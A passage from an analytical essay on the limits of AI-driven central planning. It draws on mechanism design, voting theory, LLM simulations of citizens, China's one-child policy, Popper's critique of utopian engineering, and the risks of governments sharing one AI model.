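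An, Li and Yang (2001), in *China's Great Leap*, attribute about 52 per cent of the fall in grain output to the state taking so much grain that farmers were too weak to work well, another 29 per cent to the diversion of labour and other resources from farming, and 16 per cent to the weather. The later published version, Li and Yang's *The Great Leap Forward*, lowers the combined share of the two policies from about 80 per cent to 61 per cent. Neither version isolates the effect of the false reports. An AI planner that knew about farming would have rejected the pamphlets, but it would still have taken too much grain if it had relied on the provinces' figures.

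Today a government could estimate the harvest from satellite images, so a fraud on this scale would be hard to keep up. Other facts are much harder to check from outside, such as how much fuel a factory could do without or how much a family would give up for a bigger flat.

### Rules that make honesty pay

The best answer to this comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules under which people do best by telling the truth. A simple fix for the fuel rule is to meet every request up to a common ceiling, set so that all the fuel is used. With nine requests for 90 and one for 135, the ceiling is 90, and the manager who padded his request gains nothing.

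If that factory really did need 135, the repair would make it bear the entire shortage of 45 units, whereas the old rule would have left every factory about 5 per cent short. The repair also works only if managers don't want more fuel than they can use. If they can sell the surplus, all ten will ask for as much as possible, and each factory will get 90 whatever it needs.

In 1971 the Soviet government tried a cleverer bonus scheme, which Weitzman analysed in *The new Soviet incentive model*. A ministry proposed a target and a bonus, and the factory could then choose its own target. Suppose the ministry proposes 100 machines and a bonus of 1,000 roubles. Each machine the factory adds to its target raises the planned bonus by 10 roubles. Each machine it makes beyond its target adds only 7 roubles, and each machine it falls short by takes away 13.

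| Target the factory chooses | Machines it makes | Bonus in roubles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 | 1,000 + 20 × 7 = 1,140 |
| 120 | 120 | 1,000 + 20 × 10 = 1,200 |
| 140 | 120 | 1,000 + 40 × 10 − 20 × 13 = 1,140 |

A manager whose factory can make 120 machines therefore does best by reporting 120. If she isn't sure how many it can make, her best target is one she has a 50% chance of meeting, since (13 − 10)/(13 − 7) = 1/2.

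The scheme broke down the next year, because planners tend to set future targets partly by looking at current performance. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) called this habit almost universal in economic planning. If the ministry sees 120 machines and proposes 120 the next year for the same 1,000 roubles, the honest factory has earned 200 extra roubles once, but now has to make 20 more machines a year just to get its ordinary bonus. The Soviet rules were supposed to stay fixed for five years, which would have let honest factories earn the extra money for longer.

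Economists have disputed whether Soviet planners behaved this way. David Granick argued from statistics that they did not. In reply, *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning* presented East German data in which targets did respond to performance. Grigoriadis states in lecture notes that the 1971 scheme, which let factories choose their own targets, did not work in practice. The soft budgets Kornai described would have weakened it anyway, because a factory that expects to be rescued has little reason to fear a penalty.

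An AI planner could make the ratchet worse. If it updates every target daily, a factory that produces more than usual on Monday will get a higher target on Tuesday. To keep factories from hiding how much they can produce, the government would have to promise to ignore some of what it learned, and factories would have to believe the promise.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to any rule that uses people's reported rankings to choose one option. If at least three options can win and people may rank them in any order, the rule either lets one person decide every outcome or sometimes rewards someone for lying about their preferences. For example, a voter whose favourite has no chance may do better by ranking her second choice first.

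The theorem's result can be avoided when people's preferences follow a simple pattern. If a town has to choose a single tax rate, and everyone prefers rates closer to their own ideal, it can ask each person for their ideal rate and pick the middle one, and nobody can gain by lying. Packages of many connected reforms rarely fit such a pattern, because people care about different parts of them.

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem concerns a possible sale where the owner and the buyer each know only what the goods are worth to themselves, and nobody can tell beforehand whether a sale would benefit both. No rule can make every worthwhile sale happen while also keeping both sides honest, leaving both free to refuse, and avoiding an outside subsidy. Suppose a load of fuel is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 roubles to each of two factories. Even the best rule that meets these three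 conditions allows a sale only when the buyer values the fuel at least 25 roubles more than the owner does, which loses about 16 per cent of the possible gains.

The theorem limits markets just as much, so it is no argument for them over planning. A planner even has an advantage, because the state can pay a subsidy or forbid the factories to refuse. More computing power doesn't help, because the difficulty is that people keep information to themselves. But if an AI system could work out from a factory's machinery that the fuel was worth between 40 and 60 roubles to the factory, the manager would have much less room to lie.

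### Taxes designed by AI systems

AI researchers have tried to build people's reactions into the design of a policy. The best-known early attempt was the AI Economist, a project at the software company Salesforce from 2020 to 2022. Simulated workers gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses on a small grid, while an AI planner set their income tax. The workers and the planner both learned by trial and error, so the planner's learning took into account how workers changed their behaviour under each tax. Its taxes scored 16 per cent higher on a combined measure of equality and productivity than those set by a well-known formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez. Some workers also learned to pay less tax by alternating between high and low incomes, which works when the top slice of income is taxed at a lower rate.

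Newer versions use language models as the citizens. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 workers, each with a short biography and a skill level based on American census data. One is a 32-year-old founder who feels that high taxes punish success. The workers choose their hours, and the planner, also a language model, adjusts the rates in seven tax brackets and shares the revenue equally among everyone. Its objective is to maximize total welfare, with more weight on people with low incomes.

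The planner's final tax schedule scored 93 per cent higher than actual American rates, while a schedule that the researchers found by systematically varying the rates scored 114 per cent higher. In *TaxAgent* (2025), by contrast, a tax designed by a language model beat the Saez formula and two other systems, so the ranking seems to depend on the simulation.

Using AI to correct a plan every hour may work less well than correcting it less often. In a simulation by Karten and colleagues, a planner that could change taxes every 8 steps reached 62 per cent of the best welfare level. When it had to wait 128 steps, it reached 90 per cent. The workers needed that long to finish adjusting, so a planner that revised taxes sooner was reacting to people who were still working out how to respond to the last change.

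The researchers also let workers vote each year on whether to replace the planner, and they argue that this mitigates the Lucas critique because the rules can change along with the economy. Even without voting, their design addresses part of the critique, since the workers respond to each new tax. But the researchers assume that a small language model responds to taxes as Americans do, and they don't compare the simulated workers with real taxpayers. The simulated workers can't emigrate, retrain or hide income. Some of the 93 per cent probably also comes from a penalty that the researchers built in, which removes a large part of a worker's measured welfare when the language model, acting as that worker, judges the tax unsatisfactory.

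### Testing simulated people against real ones

Other researchers have compared language models with real people, with mixed results. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) cites work in which models predicted the results of economic field experiments, but less reliably when gender, ethnicity or social norms were involved. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), models read a description of a person and some political content, then gave the ratings they thought that person would give. They reproduced several patterns in how people change their beliefs, but the paper concludes that researchers still need human data to estimate the size of an effect. Planners usually need to know the size, because a tax that may be worth having if it makes people work 1 per cent less may not be if it makes them work 10 per cent less.

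Some of the errors are systematic. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) reports that simulated people mind losses less than real people do and care less about the future. Suppose a plan takes away people's gardens now and promises better housing in ten years. Simulated residents would give up the gardens too easily and also undervalue the housing. The first error overstates support for the plan and the second understates it, and the planner couldn't tell from the simulation which was larger. Newer models may do better.

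Simulated people can also be too alike. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) cites evidence that simulated people's survey answers match human averages but vary too little. This matters when a small minority can wreck a plan. Suppose resistance to a scheme follows a bell curve, and anyone more than two standard deviations above the average refuses to take part. In a city of 100,000 people, about 2,300 would refuse, but a simulation with the right average and half the spread would predict only about three refusals.

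A language model may also seem to predict a result that was already in its data. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) introduces PolicyCast, which addresses this by giving the model only material from before a policy decision and checking its predictions against evidence collected afterwards. The paper warns that simulated groups tend to drift towards agreement when real ones would keep disagreeing, so a planner who relied on them might expect too little opposition. PolicyCast is a stricter test than most, but it covers AI policies, such as export controls and funding programmes. Predicting who will gain from an export control is easier than predicting how millions of people will change the way they work and save.

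*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists many earlier checks on simulated people, including one on 70 survey experiments and others on games about sharing money. These checks compare simulated answers with human ones, which don't exist for a sweeping plan that nobody has tried. A government could get some by trying parts of the plan in a few places first. Otherwise it has to assume that a simulation that matched people's survey answers will also match their behaviour in a new kind of society, which is close to the assumption that Lucas criticised in 1976.

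### Citizens who search for loopholes

Even a simulation that matched today's citizens perfectly could mislead a planner if those citizens later get better advice. Suppose a plan pays a grant to new firms, and the owner of an old firm can qualify by closing it and reopening under another name. The trick is worth £500 to each of 10,000 small firms. No small firm would pay a lawyer £5,000 to find it, but if an AI system could find it for £5, they all might use it, and the plan would lose £5 million. Records of earlier grants would not reveal this risk, because they date from a time when good advice was expensive.

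The planner can search for loopholes too, before the plan starts. If the rules contain 200 loopholes and its AI system finds 95 per cent of them, ten remain. Citizens have to find only one, and once somebody posts it online, everyone can use it. The planner is safest if citizens use the same AI system, because they will mostly find loopholes the planner has already closed. A bank with a better system is a bigger threat because it is more likely to find the ones that remain.

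Old laws have an advantage regardless of how well they were designed, because people have already tested them. Accountants have been looking for gaps in the income tax for generations, and governments have closed many of those they found. A sweeping plan replaces many such laws at once with rules that nobody has yet tried to cheat. Simulated cheats can do some of that testing in advance, as the AI Economist's workers did when they learned to shift their income between years. But they can exploit only what the simulation includes, so a simulated firm that cannot change its name will never discover the trick with the grant.

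Governments can also write broader rules. Many tax systems let the authorities disregard a transaction if its main purpose was to avoid tax, and a plan could treat grants the same way. That would stop most owners from closing their firms just to claim the money. But a baker whose shop really had failed and who wanted to open another would have to convince an official that she hadn't closed the first one for the grant.

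## Who sets the goal of a plan

Suppose a plan offers grants to new firms because somebody decided that the country should have more of them. The rules work, nobody cheats, and the number of new firms doubles as predicted. If people mostly wanted steady jobs, and the new firms hire by the week, the plan has met its goal but has not given people what they wanted.

An objective can leave out something that people value. If it counts new homes and gives parks no value, the highest-scoring plan will build on every hectare of park where the law allows it, since losing a park doesn't lower the score. A careless council might lose a park or two by accident, but a good optimiser will use up anything the objective omits if that raises the score even slightly. Better optimisation can therefore make an omission more harmful.

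People also leave out things they care about. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) gives an example from software. A developer knows that a system keeps data for 72 hours after users delete it, but thinks of this as a technical setting. The people who would see a privacy problem don't know about the setting. Gogoll argues that firms have no mechanism like prices to bring such knowledge together. An AI system that could question everyone involved might well connect the setting to the privacy problem.

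More knowledge doesn't help as much when people want different things. One family may want to keep a park while another wants a flat built on it, even if they understand each other perfectly. People's values can also change while a plan is running, so a plan that suited them at the start may not suit them thirty years later.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

One obvious way to settle a disagreement is to vote. Suppose a town can afford only one of a hospital, a school or a tram line, and three residents rank the three options.

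| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Hospital | School | Tram |
| Ben | School | Tram | Hospital |
| Carla | Tram | Hospital | School |

Ana and Carla prefer the hospital to the school, Ana and Ben prefer the school to the tram, and Ben and Carla prefer the tram to the hospital. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one. If the town votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, whoever sets the order of the votes determines the result.

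The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking for the group. Such a rule should put one option above another if everybody does. Its ordering of the hospital and the school should also depend only on how people order those two, whatever they think of the tram. Arrow showed that, even if everyone is honest, the only rules meeting all these conditions make one person a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

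Arrow's proof applies to an AI planner no matter how much computing power it has. If its designers say it has found the town's true ranking, they have given up one of Arrow's conditions, and the residents may reasonably ask which one.

But many groups have no cycle like this one, so the theorem doesn't show that collective decisions are meaningless. Arrow's conditions constrain parliaments as much as AI systems, so they don't give a town a reason to leave decisions with its existing institutions. An AI system might also find a fourth option, such as a minibus to a nearby hospital, that all three residents prefer to the other three.

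The theorem also assumes that the rule uses only rankings. Suppose the residents give scores out of 10 instead. Ana gives the hospital 10, the school 5 and the tram 0. Ben gives the school 10, the tram 9 and the hospital 0. Carla gives the tram 10, the hospital 2 and the school 0. The tram wins with 19 points, against 15 for the school and 12 for the hospital.

Perhaps Ana is seriously ill, though, and her 10 stands for a need twice as strong as anyone else's. If the town counts her scores double, the hospital wins with 22 points, ahead of the school with 20 and the tram with 19. An AI system could collect evidence about how ill Ana is, but how much her illness should count is a moral question.

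### A population as a control problem

China's one-child policy is a good test of these difficulties because its main goal was numerical. It was narrower than a plan to redesign all of society, but it affected marriage, work, housing and the care of old people.

The best-known scientific advocate of China's one-child policy was Song Jian, a Soviet-trained missile scientist who specialised in cybernetics, the control of machine systems. According to UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010), sociology and demography had been largely destroyed under Mao, while most defence scientists had kept working.

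In 1975 Song visited a Dutch university, where the mathematician Geert Jan Olsder told him over a beer about a study of population growth. Olsder's group had imagined an island without migration whose people had the "wrong" mix of ages, and asked how to correct it, according to Waning's *How the Chinese one-child policy sprouted by chance at the UT*. Olsder's paper, quoted in Freakonomics' *The Academic Origins of China's One Child Policy*, sets the task of "steering" a population to a prescribed age profile as quickly as possible by choosing the birth rate.

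In a simple model of this kind, everyone who survives the year becomes a year older, and the number of births is

B(t) = β(t) × Σ h(a) × F(a, t)

Here F(a, t) is the number of women aged a in year t, and h(a) is the share of her children that a woman has at that age. The sum, Σ, runs over all ages, and β(t) is the number of children per woman. An engineer can treat β as the control, like the angle of a missile's fins, and calculate which settings will bring the population to its target. But β depends on parents, who have wishes of their own, such as having a son.

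Song's group calculated that China would have 4.3 billion people by 2080 if women kept having three children each (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2018, *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?*). A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A population stays steady when women have about 2.1 children each, so at three each, every generation is about 1.43 times as large as the last. A century has about 3.7 generations, so 1 billion people would become about 3.7 billion. A young population like China's would grow more.

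The arithmetic was reasonable, but the result depended heavily on the assumed fertility rate. With 2.3 children per woman, the same calculation gives 1.4 billion, and with 3.6 it gives more than 7 billion. Song's figure of three came from a 1975 survey. When better data later put fertility that year at about 3.6, Song and a co-author wrote in a footnote that the difference had no effect on the projection.

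The group also calculated an ideal population of 700 million or less as China's target for around 2080. The country already had nearly 1 billion people, and the group concluded that women should have closer to one child than two. Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015), in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, call these claims pseudo-scientific and trace them partly to *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome that predicted environmental collapse.

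### Why the numbers persuaded leaders

The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh interviewed many of the people involved in China's one-child policy. In her account, three groups of experts competed for the leaders' attention in 1979 and 1980. Judd's (2009) review of Greenhalgh's book, *Just One Child*, describes an unequal contest. Social scientists at People's University lacked computers and good statistics, and earlier political campaigns had taught them to be careful. Liang Zhongtang, who taught at a provincial Party school, worried about the policy's effect on old people and wanted gentler limits. Song's group had computers and privileged access to statistics, and top leaders listened to them.

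Greenhalgh thinks the charts and precise figures carried great authority, even when the data were poor. Marketplace's summary of the book (2010) says Song "wowed" his audiences with computer projections. He also treated population as a biological problem, which made Liang's objections about family life seem irrelevant. *Missile Science, Population Science* (Greenhalgh, 2005) argues that Song persuaded the leaders that his solution was the only way out.

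Other accounts give Song's projections a smaller role. Chen Jian, a retired family-planning official, argued in a 2015 book that Deng Xiaoping and Chen Yun drove the policy because they thought strict population control was vital to modernisation. In a review of the book, Guan reports that two other leaders, Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang, preferred to allow two births. Whyte and colleagues date the leadership's interest in a one-child limit to 1978, before Song's projections became influential. Olsder also thinks the policy would have come without his model. The projections probably helped those who wanted a strict limit to win, but the leaders seem to have chosen the goal before they saw the projections.

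That goal was Deng's economic target of raising income per head to $1,000 by 2000, a figure he later cut to $800. Scientists announced in 1979 that this goal required a population of no more than 1.2 billion, as White (2016) explains in *China's Population Policy in Historical Context*. In September 1980 the Party published an open letter defending the one-child limit and warning that the population could otherwise reach 1.5 billion by the end of the century.

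If total output in 2000 were fixed at $960 billion, output per person would be $800 with a population of 1.2 billion and $640 with 1.5 billion. But a child born in 1981 would be 19 in 2000, so an objective that stops in 2000 includes nearly all the cost of raising that child and almost none of the work the child will do as an adult.

### What the policy did

Chinese fertility fell from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the decade. Whyte and colleagues calculate that at least 70 per cent of the decline since 1970 came before the one-child policy. During the 1970s the government ran a campaign called "later, longer, fewer", which demanded later marriage, longer gaps between births, and no more than two children in cities or three in the countryside. Chen considers that campaign mainly voluntary. Whyte and colleagues disagree, and describe officials who tracked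 women's menstrual cycles and harassed those with unauthorised pregnancies until they agreed to an abortion.

Coercion became more severe after 1980. In 1983, China carried out 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations. In some villages, officials forced women onto trucks and took them to have abortions. White reports that officials were under such strong pressure to meet sterilisation targets that they sterilised many women who had finished having children and were already using contraception. Those operations counted toward the targets but prevented few births, if any.

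Rural families had practical reasons to want a son. Daughters usually joined their husbands' families, and old people without a son could end up destitute. Some parents killed baby girls, and from the mid-1980s more used abortion to avoid having a daughter. In 1984 the government began letting many rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl.

That exception would not have skewed the sex ratio by itself. If 100 couples follow the rule and boys and girls are equally likely, about 50 have a boy and stop. The other 50 have a girl and then a second child, which adds about 25 boys and 25 girls, for a total of about 75 of each. The imbalance came from parents who intervened to get a son, and from some who hid their daughters from officials. By the 2010 census, China had about 118 boys for every 100 girls at birth, compared with the normal 105 or so. The policy wasn't the only cause,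 since South Korea's ratio reached about 116 in 1990 without such a limit.

The creators of China's one-child policy meant it to last only 30 years. China announced a general two-child limit in 2015, allowed three children in 2021 and has since dropped the restrictions. By then its population was ageing rapidly and its leaders wanted more births, but many couples no longer wanted more children. The government had changed its objective, but changing the rule could not reverse four decades of falling fertility.

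### How many births it prevented

Chinese officials have often claimed that the one-child policy prevented 400 million births. The figure comes from an official study that drew a straight line through China's birth rates from 1950 to 1970 and extended it to 1998. The gap between that line and the actual birth rate came to 338 million births. Officials later rounded the number up to 400 million and moved the starting date from 1970 to 1980, which credited the policy with births prevented in the 1970s, before it began.

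Whyte and colleagues compared the official projection for China with 16 countries whose birth rates in 1970 were similar to China's. By 1998 those countries averaged about 22 births per thousand people, while the official projection for China was 28. Much of the supposed effect would therefore have happened anyway.

The demographer Daniel Goodkind used the same 16 countries to defend the official figure. In *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions* (Goodkind, 2017), he estimated that all the birth limits since 1970 had made China's population 360 to 520 million smaller by 2015. He attributed up to 400 million of that reduction to the one-child programme. Some demographers asked the journal to withdraw the article, according to *Analysis of China's one-child policy sparks uproar* (Hvistendahl, 2017).

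Goodkind's estimate for the one-child programme depends on an assumption about what would have happened without it. Wang and colleagues could reproduce his result only by assuming that fertility would have jumped from 2.8 to 4.6 children per woman in a single year, which they call absurd. They add that the realistic alternative was to keep the earlier limits, since nobody expected China to abandon birth control altogether.

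Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng (2019), in *Assessing the impact of the "one-child policy" in China*, tried to build that alternative statistically. They weighted other countries so that their average resembled China before each policy began, then compared China's later fertility with that average. They estimated that the 1970s campaign had reduced the population by about 85 million by the end of that decade, while the one-child policy had no statistically significant effect.

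Goodkind, in his *Formal comment* (2019) on the study, objected to the mixture for the one-child years because it was 75 per cent South Korea, whose economy was growing extremely fast. He also argued that fertility would have risen to about four children per woman without the policy. His reasons were that many parents had put off having children in the 1970s, and that the end of collective farming left officials less able to watch them and old people more dependent on their families. He found it hard to believe that sterilising nearly a quarter of Chinese women in the early 1980s made no difference.

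When Chinese officials introduced the one-child limit, they also relaxed the rules on late marriage, and the average age at first marriage fell by about two years. Couples who would have had their first child in 1983 had it in 1981 instead, so births rose even as officials prevented many second and third children. The limit probably prevented some births, but the claim that it prevented 400 million assumes that births would have rebounded without it, which no one can observe. If the true number is small, the policy also explains little of China's ageing, but that does not lessen the harm it did to women.

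### Which errors were in the goal

A competent AI system would have caught many of the mistakes. It would have questioned the fertility figure, allowed for the effect of rising incomes and schooling, and noticed that earlier marriage would bring births forward. It would also have found a gentler plan. Liang proposed allowing two children, with late marriage and long gaps between births, and Goodkind cites a 1985 calculation by John Bongaarts and Greenhalgh that this could have kept the population below 1.2 billion in 2000. The 2000 census counted about 1.27 billion people, so the actual policy missed that target.

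The one-child policy was therefore not a technically sound plan, so its failure alone doesn't show that sound plans fail. But correcting the calculation would have left the goal unchanged. If the leaders had asked a perfect demographer how to reach 700 million people by 2080, the answer would still have involved fertility well below two children per woman. And if neither the objective nor the list of permitted methods protected women from forced abortion, the calculation would have included no reason to avoid it.

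Better information could have prevented some of the harm. Officials could have learned from any village why farmers needed sons. Other harm came from a choice leaders made. In internal debates, they discussed the risk of having too few workers, soldiers and people to care for the old, but treated it as secondary to growth. Liang had told them what the policy would do to families, and they had overruled his objection. An AI system that interviewed every household would have given them much better evidence for that same objection.

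### Learning the goal from people

The best reply is that nobody should give an AI planner a fixed goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed building AI systems that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. Such a system would have reason to ask before building on a park, because if nobody had specified the park's value, it would treat that value as unknown rather than zero.

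In an early experiment called Democratic AI, researchers at Google DeepMind trained an AI system to design a rule for sharing money that would win votes. Four people at a time played an investment game. Each received some coins, often unequal amounts, and could keep them or put them into a common fund that grew by 60 per cent. A rule then divided the fund among the players. The researchers trained simulated players on human choices and used them to train the system.

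"Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI" (2022) reported that human players in an investment game preferred an AI system's rule for dividing the proceeds to several standard ones, including equal shares and shares in proportion to the coins each player put in. The AI system's rule mostly rewarded players for the fraction of their own coins they contributed, so a poor player who gave everything did well. It returned little to anyone who gave less than about half.

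The Habermas Machine, which DeepMind researchers described in 2024, turns a small group's opinions on a political question into a group statement. Each member first writes down their opinion. A language model then drafts several possible statements, another model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The members then criticise that statement, and the system revises it.

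More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points. The voting rule, the Schulze method, can rank options even when preferences form a cycle, as they do among Ana, Ben and Carla, because it does not meet Arrow's condition that the order of two options depend only on how people rank those two.

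A single statement can hide a minority's view, so Sara Fish, Ariel Procaccia and colleagues developed a method that produces several. With five statements, any group that shares a view and makes up at least a fifth of the participants should get one that represents it reasonably well. In a test on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 Americans felt mostly or perfectly represented by the five. In 2025 Niclas Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia extended the method to handle mistakes by the language model and a limit on the statements' total length. They tried it on people's suggestions for improving a city and on reviews of medicines.

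These methods could greatly reduce omissions. A ministry could hear from millions of people in their own words, so a farmer could bring up sons even if no survey included a question about them. The ministry could also repeat the exercise every few years as people's values changed. The designers would still choose whom to ask, what to ask and how to combine the answers. DeepMind's researchers chose majority support as the goal for their sharing rule. In a group of three poorer players and one richer one, a rule can win majority support even if the richer player loses every time.

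### From a statement to a plan

People can agree on a statement without agreeing on what to do. Five residents might endorse "We should build more homes while protecting green space." A plan has to specify which field to build on, and a resident who grows vegetables there may then withdraw her support. Better drafting can make the statement more precise, but the residents may have endorsed it partly because it didn't name a field.

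Small groups can also agree because the people a plan would hurt are absent. If a plan would badly hurt 10 per cent of the population, a random group of five has a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of including none of them. A random assembly of 200 would include about 20, who could explain the harm but would lose a vote by 180 to 20. Letting the assembly choose five statements wouldn't guarantee them a statement of their own either, because they make up less than a fifth of its members. Even if they got one, the government could still build only one road or adopt only one marriage law.

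Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments gave their views on real political questions, but nobody lost a home or a job because of the statement the group chose. The investment game is closer to a plan in this respect because its players could lose money. But the sums were small, and the players never had to live with one another afterwards.

A good planner would try to compensate the people a plan harms. If a new road is worth £100 million to its users and costs the people beside it £60 million, the users could pay them £70 million and both groups would be better off. An AI system could help find such bargains and work out who should pay whom, provided people didn't exaggerate their losses.

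China used payments as well as force to limit families to one child. According to Gietel-Basten and colleagues, families with one child could get an allowance until the child was 14, along with easier access to schools, housing and health care. This benefited city couples who wanted only one child anyway. But a farmer whose only child was a daughter would lose the allowance long before he was too old to work.

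## Why changing everything at once makes errors hard to correct

A government can limit the damage from a bad plan if it notices the mistake early and reverses it. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in a 1940 lecture, "Ideal and Reality in Society", that sweeping plans make this very difficult. leontrolski (2022) reprinted the lecture in *Karl Popper on rewrites*, partly to criticize software developers who want to tear things down and build something perfect.

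### Popper's case against utopian engineering

Popper used the term "utopian engineering" for rebuilding a whole society from a blueprint. He preferred "piecemeal engineering", which changes one institution at a time, such as health insurance or the courts, to relieve the most urgent suffering. His aims were still ambitious and included avoiding unemployment and preventing war.

1. Nobody has enough experience of rebuilding whole societies to predict the results, so a sweeping plan will contain serious mistakes.
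2. People can correct a mistake only if they notice it and find its cause.
3. When many institutions change together, people cannot tell which change caused which effect.
4. Rebuilding a society causes years of hardship, so its planners have to ignore or silence complaints, including the reasonable ones.
5. The more people sacrifice for a blueprint, the less willing its supporters are to change it.
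6. Mistakes in a single institution do limited damage and are fairly easy to put right, while mistakes in a whole society are not.

Therefore a sweeping plan will probably keep its mistakes for a long time, and piecemeal reform is the more rational way to improve a society.

Popper expected the objection that engineers design whole factories on paper. He replied that engineers can do this because they have already made many mistakes on earlier machines. An AI planner would have no such experience with an untried plan.

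Popper's first premise is that planners lack the knowledge to change everything at once. In *The Open Society as an Enemy*, Alexander (2024) points out that if they lack it only because they lack experience, they might gain it by trying. Alexander still thinks Popper was right, because the Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. However, that failure is weaker evidence about AI planners than about human ones.

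### Finding out which change did the harm

Suppose a government introduces ten reforms on the same day and unemployment rises by three percentage points. Any of the ten could be the cause. Two reforms may also do harm only in combination, and ten reforms make 45 pairs. If the government repeals the wrong one, it loses a good reform and keeps the problem. Planners then usually improvise in response to one surprise after another, which Karl Popper called "unplanned planning" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*).

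But statisticians often vary many things at once and still separate the effects. An AI planner could toss a coin to decide whether each of 1,000 towns gets each of ten reforms. About 500 towns would get any given reform and about 500 would not, so the planner could estimate all ten effects from the same experiment. About 250 towns would get both reforms in any given pair. Popper's advice to change one institution at a time is therefore stricter than necessary.

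With coin tosses, only about one town would get all ten reforms, since the chance of ten heads in a row is 1 in 1,024. The planner would learn a lot about the parts of its plan but almost nothing about how the whole plan works. It could set aside fifty towns for the full package, but a new currency or constitution can't be tested town by town. To judge reforms like those, the planner would have to compare the country with its own past or with other countries.

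### Complaints and commitments

Popper pointed out that even a benevolent dictator has trouble learning whether a policy works, because people are afraid to criticise it. A sweeping plan makes this harder to learn even where people speak freely. If the government moves a million people, many of them will complain whether the plan is going well or badly, so the number of complaints is a poor guide to whether it is working.

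AI could help a great deal by reading every letter and separating people who miss their old street from people whose new well is dry. This would be less useful if the government had staked its reputation on the plan and didn't want to hear about the wells. The jobs of builders, officials and newly promoted managers would also depend on the plan continuing.

Parts of a plan that depend on one another are hard to change even when everyone sees a problem. Alexander describes how Soviet planners told funeral directors how many coffins to make, based on predicted deaths. If the plan called for 1,000 coffins and only 800 people died, the directors still had to make the other 200. Anyone there could easily have seen that the extra coffins were unnecessary, but the plan left little room for local decisions.

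An AI system could recalculate the whole plan overnight and redirect a shipment of wood, but it could not so easily reopen a school after the government had sold the building and the teachers had retired. Better computing makes instructions easier to revise, but the actions people have already taken to follow them may remain almost as hard to reverse.

Popper's distinction is less clear in practice than it sounds. While writing his main political works, he regarded the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, argues that the distinction is hard to maintain as long as Popper treats reform as a technical choice of means, because people also need to reason about ends. Popper's argument about correcting errors doesn't require a sharp line, though. It gets stronger as a government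 changes more of society's connected institutions before checking the results.

### When governments share an AI system

A government that cannot run an experiment can still learn from its neighbours. If one country replaces its income tax with a land tax and the country next door does not, both can compare the results. They lose this comparison if they take advice from the same AI system and adopt the same plan.

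Governments that all follow one AI system give up independent judgement, and this loss can outweigh a gain in accuracy. If two governments each choose the right plan 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one is right is 91 per cent, and the other can then copy it. If both switch to the same AI system, which is right 80 per cent of the time, that chance falls to 80 per cent. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved a general result of this kind in 2021. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) summarises it as showing that sharing one algorithm can make society worse off even if that algorithm is better than any alternative.

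If two different AI systems are each right 80 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, at least one of them will be right 96 per cent of the time. The second system need not be less accurate than the first. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites work showing that, for many tasks, equally accurate models give conflicting predictions about the same person.

Running more copies of one model helps very little. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten AI agents bet on 50 questions and measured how far their errors coincided. If the average correlation between two agents' errors is ρ, then n agents are worth about

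n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. For agents built on the same model, ρ was about 0.68, so ten were worth about 1.4. By the same formula, a hundred would be worth less than 1.5. The market of ten was right 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for one agent working alone, though the gap is within the margin of error. A cabinet that consulted ten copies of one system and heard ten similar answers should treat them as little more than one opinion.

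Using models from different companies may help less than governments hope. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* describes research suggesting that as models grow, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) accordingly distinguishes the danger of one widely used model failing from the danger of several failing at once. A treaty that gave every country its own AI system would address only the danger of a single model failing.

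It is also hard to say how much agreement between models is too much. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that the answer depends on what one counts as independence and on which models and questions one compares. For example, suppose two models each get 20 per cent of questions wrong. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 4 per cent of the questions. But if half the questions are easy and neither model misses them, each must get 40 per cent of the hard ones wrong. Even if their errors on the hard questions are unrelated, both will be wrong on 8 per cent of the total. The models then seem to share errors twice as often as chance would predict, only because the same questions are hard for both.

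When two governments make the same mistake, the people living under their plans are affected the same way whatever the cause. But the cause matters for the remedy, because switching models won't help if the question is too hard for all of them.

Plans can also go wrong because they are identical. Suppose cotton prices are high and an AI system advises a country to switch a third of its wheat fields to cotton. That may be excellent advice for one country, but if thirty countries follow it, the price of cotton will fall and the price of bread will rise. A good system would predict this if it had information on how many governments it was advising, and might even coordinate them. But if the governments kept their plans secret from one another, each would get a plan that was sound on the assumption that the others changed nothing.

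### What a trial is worth

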